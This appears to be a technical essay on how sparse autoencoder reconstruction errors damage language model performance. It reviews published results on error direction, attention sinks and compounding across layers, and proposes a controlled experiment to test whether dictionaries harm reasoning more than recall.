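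Most of the evidence that sparse dictionaries capture abstract features poorly comes from experiments that did not measure task accuracy with reconstructions in place of the activations. Some evidence suggests that dictionaries can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. But this result is not specific to abstract features, so it suggests that every kind of task would suffer.

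### Dictionary errors and random errors

Researchers can test a model's sensitivity to dictionary errors without any task, by comparing them with random errors of the same length. Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, did this in 2024 with Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. For each activation x with reconstruction error e, Gurnee also made a randomly altered activation:

x_random = x + ‖e‖u

Here u is a random unit vector. The reconstruction and the random alternative are equally far from x, but in the residual stream the reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

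Reconstructions tend to have slightly smaller norms than the original activations, but this did not explain why the dictionary's errors do more harm than random errors. Another possible explanation was that the dictionary's errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce one another, while random errors are independent. When Gurnee replaced the activation at just one token, both kinds of error did less harm, but the dictionary's error still had more than twice the effect of the random error at that token. Accumulation across tokens therefore adds to the damage but does not explain the difference.

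The gap also varied greatly between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as random errors, but many did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers. The tokens with the largest average gaps seemed rarer than usual, but Gurnee found no correlation between a token's frequency and its gap, and no other obvious pattern.

Anders had used the same dictionaries and found that splicing at different layers worsened the model's predictions on different LAMBADA examples. The two results are compatible because splicing at any layer can change the predictions at a difficult token a lot, while raising the right word's probability at one layer and lowering it at another.

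Random directions are a weak baseline, however. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but real activations vary mostly along a few directions. A random error spreads over all the dimensions, so most of it probably falls in directions that carry little information.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with more realistic errors. They took two activations from other text, x₁ and x₂, and moved x in the direction of their difference:

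x_mixture = x + ‖e‖(x₁ − x₂) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline used the direction x₁ − x, which does extra damage because it partly erases the original activation. The new direction avoids this erasure.

Gurnee's result for random directions replicated, but most of the gap disappeared with the new baseline. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones gave similar results. They matched the dictionary errors almost exactly at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers.

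In GPT-2, then, dictionary errors do about as much harm as real content differences of the same length. The errors fall in directions the model uses, but they are not pathological. Both studies averaged their results over 128-token passages of ordinary web text, so they do not show whether the errors harm some abilities more than others. GPT-2 small is also too weak for a meaningful test of multi-step reasoning.

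Harm is not proportional to the length of an error either. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched errors to different lengths, the predictions barely changed at first, then changed at a fairly steady rate. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, an online research post, describes a sharper version of this effect. As an activation moves gradually from one text's value to another's, later layers may barely respond for most of the way and then change suddenly. A harmless error could therefore become harmful if distribution shift, or a dictionary at an earlier layer, made it slightly longer.

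*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from latents lack these plateaus, even when their statistics resemble those of real activations. How latents combine seems to affect the model's behavior, and a list of individual latents may not capture this.

### Predictable error and the remainder

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues examined what the errors consist of. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation, which splits the error into two parts:

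e = Bx + n

Bx is the linearly predictable part of the error, and n is the nonlinear remainder. If a dictionary lacks a direction for French text, and this direction is at right angles to all the others, the error is the component of x along the missing direction, which a matrix can calculate exactly. If instead the encoder activates a wrong latent only when two particular features occur together, no matrix can fully predict the error, so part of it falls in n.

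Depending on the dictionary, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The predictable share was smaller for larger dictionaries, as one would expect if they had learned some of the missing directions. But in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, increasing dictionary size at a fixed L0 left the unpredictable part of the error about the same size. Allowing more latents per token reduced it.

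The encoder is probably not the main cause of the remainder. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged.

They also trained new SAEs on the predictable part of the error and on the remainder. The SAE for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The remainder may therefore contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn, which makes it a natural place to look for computation that sparse features cannot represent.

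To measure how much each part contributed to delta loss, the researchers added the parts back separately. They ran Gemma 2 9B with either x̂ + Bx or x̂ + n substituted at layer 20 and compared the results with ordinary splicing. Adding back each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, though the predictable part may have had a slightly larger effect than its size would suggest.

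Restoring the remainder helped no more than expected from its size, which is some evidence that this part of the error does not contain especially important computation. But the test measured average loss on ordinary text, which could hide a severe effect on a few decisive tokens.

### The direction used for attention sinks

Delisle and Tan found a case in which a small part of the error caused a disproportionately large share of the harm. It involves attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. The attention weights in each head must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Early MLPs mark the sink tokens with enormous values, nearly all along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most.

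Ordinary dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, but at a cost. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along PC1. This left few latents for anything else about those tokens. Delisle and Tan therefore removed PC1 before training and added it back afterwards:

| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | Reduction in error outside PC1 | Reduction in delta loss |
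|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

In five of these six models, delta loss fell by a larger percentage than the error did. In Pythia-1.4B, removing 1.6% of the error removed more than 10% of the damage. This is possibly because many later tokens attend to the sinks, which would spread any error there through the rest of the text. The delta-loss figures come from only one training run per model, and the changes in the Gemma models were only 0.002 to 0.004 nats.

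This supports the idea that models are more sensitive to some errors than to others, but not the idea that reasoning suffers most. Attention sinks are part of how models process text in general, so damage to them could affect almost any task.

They also can explain little of the accuracy that the Gemma 2 models lost on MMLU and HellaSwag. Those models used Gemma Scope dictionaries, for which the unexplained share of variance is only about 2% to 5% higher outside PC1 than overall.

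For other models, massive activations can make a reconstruction score on a reasoning test hard to interpret. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B left less than 10% of the variance unexplained at most layers on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. At first sight, this suggests that the dictionaries captured nearly everything the model used. But when a dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly,

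unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − PC1's share of the variance)

If PC1 held 90% of the variance, a dictionary could miss everything else and still leave only 10% unexplained.

### Errors that pass between layers

*ReSAE* describes dictionaries that reconstruct less of the activations but preserve the model's predictions better. Much of what the residual stream contains at one layer is still there several layers later, and separate dictionaries waste latents by representing it repeatedly. The method first predicts a later activation from an earlier one with a matrix A and an offset c, then trains the later dictionary only on what this prediction misses:

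r = x_later − (A x_earlier + c)

To reconstruct the later activation, it applies A and c to the earlier reconstruction and adds the dictionary's reconstruction of r.

In Pythia-1.4B, these residualized dictionaries explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. Yet the residualized versions always had lower loss when the researchers replaced four layers and gave every dictionary clean activations, so matching the activations more closely did not preserve the predictions better.

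The researchers also replaced between four and seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 160 latents per token at each layer. This table gives the range of delta loss across three choices of layers:

| Dictionaries | Input to each dictionary | Delta loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Residualized | Clean activations | 0.026–0.058 |
| Residualized | Activations altered by earlier replacements | 0.743–1.093 |
| Ordinary | Activations altered by earlier replacements | 1.591–2.371 |

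With the residualized dictionaries, the damage was more than ten times as large when errors could pass from one replacement to the next as when each dictionary received clean inputs. With clean inputs, early replacements don't affect the output, because the last replacement overwrites the whole residual stream. The comparison therefore shows how much harm arises between the replaced layers, where the model processes altered activations and later dictionaries reconstruct the results.

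Residualizing did not always help. When the researchers replaced Pythia's layers in sequence, ordinary dictionaries did better at the lowest number of active latents per token (L0), and residualized ones did better only at 160 and 320. With too few active latents, the dictionary may fail to represent what is new at each layer, and the matrix cannot supply it.

These results show that errors can compound within a model as well as over the steps of a written solution. They may also help explain why Llama-3.1-8B's loss rose so steeply as Chen and colleagues spliced in more dictionaries. But the experiments measured loss on general text, so they do not show which abilities suffer when errors pass between layers.

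### Equal errors, different abilities

Training dictionaries on the model's predictions separates error size from damage even more clearly. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) dropped the reconstruction term from the training objective. They spliced the dictionary into GPT-2 small during training and minimised the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and spliced models, plus a sparsity penalty.

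At the same L0, end-to-end dictionaries caused less than 45% of the delta loss of ordinary ones. One end-to-end dictionary needed an average of 27.5 latents per token to reach a delta loss of 0.144 nats, while an ordinary dictionary needed 69.4 to reach 0.145. But the end-to-end dictionary reconstructed the activations much less accurately, both where it was inserted and at every later layer. Lee and Heimersheim found that GPT-2 was relatively insensitive to such errors until their norms became very large.

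A dictionary of this kind might produce the right predictions through a different computation from the original model's. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained another version to also keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. It performed about as well at a given L0, so most of the improvement did not depend on changing the later computation.

Low average damage does not guarantee that a particular ability survives. The clearest evidence comes from *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2 small. In each pair, one dictionary was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was also trained to preserve whatever a simple linear model could predict from the original activations.

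The two dictionaries in each pair had the same architecture, were trained on the same text in the same order, and had almost identical reconstruction errors. On ordinary web text, the dictionaries trained with the extra objective preserved the model's predictions slightly better, with a KL divergence 1% to 3% lower.

On a test of names, the order was the reverse of the average on web text. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". In all three pairs, the dictionary with the extra objective was slightly less accurate, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

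Distribution shift alone is an unlikely cause, because both dictionaries in a pair were trained on the same text. Errors did not compound over a written answer either, because the model chose a single name. The two dictionaries differed in which parts of the activations they preserved.

The size of the error therefore does not predict which ability a model will lose. It also does not reliably predict delta loss when dictionaries have different training objectives, and a model can perform worse on a particular task even when its average loss is lower. Engels and colleagues found that harm was proportional to the size of the error, but they compared two parts of the same dictionary's error and measured only average loss.

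### Explanations that existing data cannot separate

Poorly captured abstraction and distribution shift are hard to separate as explanations because the tasks that need the most abstraction also tend to have the least familiar text. Long chains of thought, random walks on a word graph and few-shot prompts full of arrows are rare in web pages. Dictionaries trained on reasoning traces have features that those trained on web text lack, but no published study seems to have compared the two by splicing them into a model and scoring its solutions.

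More abstract tasks also tend to be longer. A model could fail at long mathematics problems because the dictionary loses intermediate results, or because every token carries a small risk of a fatal mistake. Hu and colleagues' sparser adapters led to more repetition on hard problems than length alone would predict, which suggests that a constant risk per token doesn't fully explain the damage. But harder problems could raise that risk in several ways, and the adapters replaced only the changes that reasoning training had made to the MLPs.

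Poorly captured abstraction can also be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to particular directions. If squared error led a dictionary to neglect a low-variance direction that identifies a task, the result would look like a failure to represent abstract information. The two explanations differ on whether a sparse dictionary could represent the information if it were trained to do so. Task vector cleaning suggests that it could for simple tasks such as naming opposites, but nobody has shown whether it could for multi-step reasoning.

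When researchers splice in several dictionaries, distribution shift and compounding become partly the same process, because each replacement makes the next dictionary's input less like its training data. The Gemma results show that this process causes most of the damage, but they don't show how much comes from later dictionaries reconstructing these inputs poorly and how much from the model's own layers amplifying the original error.

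## An experiment that could decide the question

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to replace a model's activations with reconstructions from sparse dictionaries, score its answers on tasks that differ in only one respect, and compare the drops in score with those caused by other kinds of damage. Nobody appears to have run the full experiment proposed here, although several studies of dictionaries and of compressed models have carried out parts of it.

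The model must do each task well enough with its original activations for a drop in accuracy to be measurable. Instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B would do for most of the tasks. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that it scored 76.8% on GSM8K and 30.2% on MATH-500. Planning probably needs a larger model.

### Pairs of tasks

Each pair holds the material constant and changes what the model has to do with it:

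| Ability | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Which state contains Dallas? What is the capital of Texas? | What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas? |
| In-context learning | An invented labelling rule, stated in words | The same rule, shown only through 16 examples |
| Long context | The answer appears 50 tokens before the question | The same sentence appears 3,000 tokens before the question |
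| Written reasoning | The next step of a correct partial solution | The whole solution |
| Planning | The last word of a rhyming line | The whole rhyming line |

The two-step questions should use the same facts as the one-step questions because many kinds of damage affect obscure facts most. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) studied quantisation, which reduces the resources needed to run a model by rounding its numbers, in this case the activations of four models to four bits. Even at the best settings, each model lost 43% to 51% of its correct answers to questions that none of the other three could answer. On questions that all three others could answer, Qwen3-1.7B lost 19% and the other models 6% to 9%. If the two-step questions involved more obscure facts, they would seem more easily damaged for that reason alone.

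A spliced model can also fail a two-step question because it has lost one of the facts. If it keeps 90% of its one-step answers and the losses are independent, it should keep about 81% of its two-step answers even when its ability to combine facts is unharmed. The most informative cases are therefore those where the spliced model still gets both one-step questions right but now gets the two-step question wrong.

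In the in-context learning test, the prompt that states the rule should be padded with unrelated text to match the length of the prompt with 16 examples. The rule should be invented, such as labelling animals "blue" and tools "green", so that the model can't recall the answer from training.

The long-context prompts should all have the same length, with the question at the end, so that only the position of the evidence changes. This avoids the problem in GPT-2, where position and the amount of context increased together. The evidence should also contradict what the model learned in training, as in one of the tests in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023). Otherwise the model could answer from memory. The prompts should use ordinary prose rather than strings of random tokens, because Sathyanarayanan and Xu found an improvement that showed up in a test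 in ordinary words but not in recall tests built from random tokens.

### The splice

The experimenter would replace activations with the dictionary's reconstructions at every token except the first, which often has an enormous activation. They would add no error terms and let the model compute its attention patterns as usual. The dictionaries would go in a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, first one at a time and then all together. *ReSAE* includes a useful measure for the last case, overinteraction, which is near zero when replacing activations at several layers does about as much harm as the individual replacements added together.

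The experiment would use L0 values of 20, 80 and 320 at each layer, with widths of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the change in predictions follows a power law in squared error as width varies, which makes it easier to choose dictionaries that do moderate harm. Too much harm would make every comparison useless. For example, when Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded Qwen3-1.7B to four bits without first spreading out its largest values, perplexity rose to about 35,000, and random noise of the same size did exactly as much damage as the real error on every test.

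Each dictionary would have two versions with the same design, starting values and amount of training text. One would be trained on general web text and the other on text in the format of the tests but with different facts and problems. Both would be trained on contexts at least as long as the longest prompt. Another pair, at the middle layer only, would be trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

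Training only one dictionary per setting is risky because the results can depend on the random seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one dictionary design with three seeds each. On many of the scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. Two of SAEBench's metrics also got worse as training went on. The proposed experiment avoids those metrics by scoring the model's answers, but it still needs several seeds, at least for its main setting.

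The experiment would take a modest amount of compute. Three layers, three L0 values, two widths and two kinds of text make 36 ordinary dictionaries, and four extra seeds for the main setting on each kind of text bring the total to 44. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports about 12 hours on one GPU for each of its dictionaries, including those for Llama-3-8B. At that rate, 44 would take about 530 GPU-hours, although longer contexts and training on predictions would add to this.

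### Matched controls

A larger loss on reasoning would not by itself show that sparse dictionaries are the cause, because almost any damage to a model can hurt some abilities more than others. von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, a standard pruning method that uses no dictionary. By their measure, the pruned model kept 84% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

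Part of that gap arises because the scoring does not correct for guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, a plain ratio of 0.66, but retained capability R, which corrects for guessing, was 0.43. On GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, R was 0.25. On the reasoning test GPQA Diamond, the pruned model scored 23.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although the plain ratio of 0.70 made its performance look fairly robust.

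The pattern also depends on the model. The same pruning left Qwen-2.5-7B with an R of 0.90 on MMLU and 0.87 on GSM8K, so it damaged performance on both about equally. The controls must therefore use the same model as the splice.

Ordinary damage may have the opposite effect on in-context learning, harming it less than fact recall. Jin and colleagues found that removing more than 30% of a model's weights noticeably harmed its recall of facts, but it could still learn a simple classification rule from examples after losing about 60%. Models that were smaller from the start showed a similar pattern. If splicing harmed fact recall and in-context learning equally, the claim as stated would fail, but dictionaries would still harm in-context learning more, relative to fact recall, than pruning does.

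The quantity of interest is therefore the extra gap between the two versions of a task:

extra gap = (R_easy − R_hard with the dictionary) − (R_easy − R_hard with the control)

The results support the claim only if R is lower on the harder version and the extra gap is positive. If pruning and splicing both gave R values of 0.80 on the easier version and 0.60 on the harder one, the dictionary would have harmed the harder task no more than pruning did.

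One control would test whether the direction of the dictionary's error matters. It would replace each reconstruction error with a random error of equal length. The random error should point along the difference between two real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim recommend.

A similar test on quantisation shows how much the direction of an error can matter. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at one layer to three bits and measured whether models could still copy a repeated sequence. The models kept 0.1% of their original accuracy, compared with 68% when the researchers added random noise of the same size instead and 70% when they randomly flipped the signs of the rounding errors. Rounding had set many small values to zero together, which deleted part of the signal.

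Two errors of the same size may do different amounts of overall harm, so a second control should match the harm instead. The experimenter would adjust the size of the random error until the model with that error had the same average KL divergence from the original model's predictions as the spliced model, measured on held-out text of the kind the dictionary was trained on. A pruned version of the model, matched in the same way, would represent a generally weaker model.

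Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a procedure of this kind to match pruning to quantization by perplexity. Rounding the weights of Pythia-70M to six bits raised perplexity by 14.7%. The closest match Duan found was pruning 17.5% of the weights, which raised it by 13.5%. The match was less close in Gemma-2-2B, where the increases were 4.0% and 6.1%.

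KL divergence is a safer target than perplexity because it rises when predictions change, whether the predictions get better or worse, while perplexity can improve by luck. In the same study, rounding Gemma's weights to seven bits lowered perplexity by 5.6%, even though 19% of the active dictionary features changed noticeably.

Models with similar average harm can still differ in which abilities suffer. In Llama-3.2-3B, four-bit rounding and random noise gave almost the same perplexity, 8.84 and 8.94. Of the 777 factual questions the original model answered correctly, the rounded model got 227 wrong and the noisy one got 506 wrong. The extra gap should therefore be positive against both the noisy model and the pruned one, since either could have an unusual pattern of its own.

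*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests one more control, a dictionary whose directions must stay close to their random starting values. In Gemma-2-2B, such dictionaries explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. If the constrained dictionaries produced the same extra gap, the cause would more likely be sparse compression in general than the particular features the fully trained dictionaries had learned.

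### Adding the error back

If reasoning does suffer more, error restoration can show where the loss occurs. The experimenter splices in the dictionary everywhere, then adds the reconstruction error back at chosen tokens:

x′ = x̂ + m e

Here m is 1 at the chosen tokens and 0 elsewhere. In the Dallas question, we might restore the error only at "Dallas" or only at the last token. In the long-context task, restoring it at the sentence with the answer would show whether the dictionary had lost the evidence itself. When several layers have dictionaries, restoring the error at one layer is the same as leaving out that layer's dictionary.

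An equal number of random tokens should serve as a comparison. Running the test in reverse also helps, by deleting the error only at the chosen tokens, much as Rajaram and colleagues spliced only the image tokens of a vision-language model. If restoring the error at a token corrects the answer and deleting it there alone makes the answer wrong, that is strong evidence that the damage arises at that token.

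Restoring the error might help only because it makes the activation more like those that later layers normally receive. To check this, the experimenter could add back an error of the same length from a different prompt, such as one about Oakland. If that helped as much, the original error probably did not contain information specific to Dallas.

The closest published experiment is in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, which reports preliminary work from the AI Safety Camp research programme. It used Gemma-2-2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the model must choose a plural verb to agree with "girls". The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their average values in all but the last two layers. The model's preference for the right verb fell to 13% of its normal strength, on a scale where 0 is the result of replacing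 everything with averages.

Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their original strengths brought the score back to between 0.8 and 0.9. Much of the harm apparently came from losing later features that the model could no longer compute without the errors. In another test, the researchers removed errors from eight neighbouring layers at a time. The score fell most, to about 0.3, when they removed the errors from layers 11 to 18.

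This is evidence that dictionary errors matter for grammar as well as for reasoning, at least when researchers remove them from many layers at once. However, the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the original model was confident, because the score was unstable on the others. Models can also compensate for missing components, so removing errors from a few layers may understate how much the errors matter.

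A commenter on the report proposed restoring the linearly predictable part of the reconstruction error separately from the remainder. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* compares the two parts only by their effect on average loss. Repeating the comparison on the task pairs would show whether the remainder matters more for reasoning than for recall.

For written solutions, the KL divergence at each token can guide where to restore the error. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes this measurement for models rounded to three bits. Their predictions changed most at words of hesitation and barely changed at tokens that carry out the mathematics. A dictionary that disturbed hesitation words more than calculations would therefore share this pattern with at least one other kind of damage, quantization.

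### Planned words without the errors

The planning test must first establish that the intact model plans, because otherwise there is no planning for the replacement to damage. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for Haiku-style planning in open models, using open cross-layer transcoders. The researchers found no visible plan at the newline, and edits there did not control the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines. They concluded that these models choose the rhyme as they write it, though they could not exclude a plan spread too thinly for their method to detect.

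By contrast, *What's the plan?* reports signs of planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. Its method adds a direction to the residual stream at one token, either the newline or the last word of the first line, whichever works better. The two results may be compatible if most models store information about the rhyme at that last word, as Qwen3 appears to.

Gemma-3-27B is a good candidate for the test because Ma and Rui found that it relied on rhyme information at the newline, and Google DeepMind has released dictionaries for it. The experimenter would first train a probe on the original activations to identify the coming rhyme, then apply it to the reconstructions. If the probe failed, a new one trained on the reconstructions would show whether the information was still there in another form.

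A plan that a probe can read may still be useless to the model. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". That representation does not help the model choose the next word, "is", so it is not planning in their sense. The experiment therefore also has to test whether the spliced model can write the line.

*What's the plan?* has a suitable way to score the result. It removes the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then has a model fill in the missing word. If that word still tends to belong to the original rhyme family, the rest of the second line must lead towards it. The original model should fill in the word, because a spliced model might fail to supply one that rhymes even when the line leads towards it.

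The experimenter would replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions first only at the end of the first line, and then at every token. If the first replacement removes the plan for the rhyme, the reconstruction probably fails to capture that plan. If the rhyme can still be decoded with the probe and the output gets worse only when every token is replaced, the reconstructions more likely disrupt the computation that turns the plan into a sentence.

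### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of uneven damage lead to different expectations about the extra gap:

| Explanation | Dictionary trained on the task's text | Dictionary trained to preserve predictions | Single steps of a solution | Restoring the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features capture abstract computation poorly | Gap remains | Gap remains | More harm to steps that combine information | Helps most where the model stores intermediate results |
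| Distribution shift | Gap mostly disappears | Gap remains if the text is still unfamiliar | Harm mostly disappears with familiar text | Helps most at unfamiliar kinds of token |
| Compounding errors | Gap shrinks only if overall error does | Gap shrinks only if overall error does | Equal harm to every step | Helps gradually as more tokens are restored |
| Sensitive directions | Gap may remain | Gap mostly disappears | More harm to steps that use those directions | A small part of the error gives most of the benefit |

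If compounding errors alone caused the gap, noise matched on KL divergence should produce about the same gap as the dictionary, because both would add a small risk of error at every step. The strongest support for the original claim would be a gap that remained after training on the task's own text, training on predictions and scoring single steps, and that larger dictionaries with higher L0 did not remove.

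Mixed results are likely. Suppose the extra gap were 0.15 with a dictionary trained on general text and 0.05 with one trained on the task's text. Distribution shift would then account for about two thirds of the gap, and one or more of the other explanations would account for the rest. The dictionary trained on task text might also have learned features specific to the test's format, so the experimenter should check it on problems written in a different style.

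With so many settings, some would match one of these predictions by chance, so the researchers should decide beforehand which layer, L0 and width count as the main test and how large a gap would matter. Sathyanarayanan and Xu set their criteria in advance when they tested five ways to repair or explain quantisation damage, none of which worked. One of the five was to protect the directions to which the loss was most sensitive.

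### How many questions are needed

Suppose, for illustration, that the original model answers 60% of the two-step questions correctly, the model with matched noise 50%, and the spliced model 45%. The drops are 10 and 15 percentage points, so the experiment would have to detect a difference of 5 points.

Both damaged models answer the same questions, so only those on which they disagree contribute to the difference. Suppose the noisy model alone is right on 15% of the questions and the spliced model alone on 10%. The variance per question is

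0.15 + 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.2475

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2475 / 0.05² ≈ 780

The test also has to show that the difference is not the same on one-step questions. If each damaged model is the only one to answer correctly on 7.5% of those, this adds 0.15 to the variance, assuming the two kinds of question are independent. The test would then need about 1,250 sets of questions. It would need more if many sets shared a fact, such as the capital of Texas, because their results would not be independent. For the same reason, 50 rhyming lines written from one opening line provide much less evidence than 50 lines from different openings.

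Adding more questions cannot make up for having too few dictionaries. Suppose three dictionaries with different seeds gave differences of 2, 5 and 8 points. The average is 5, but with three values the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to 12.5. Five dictionaries with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between 1.3 and 8.7, which excludes zero.
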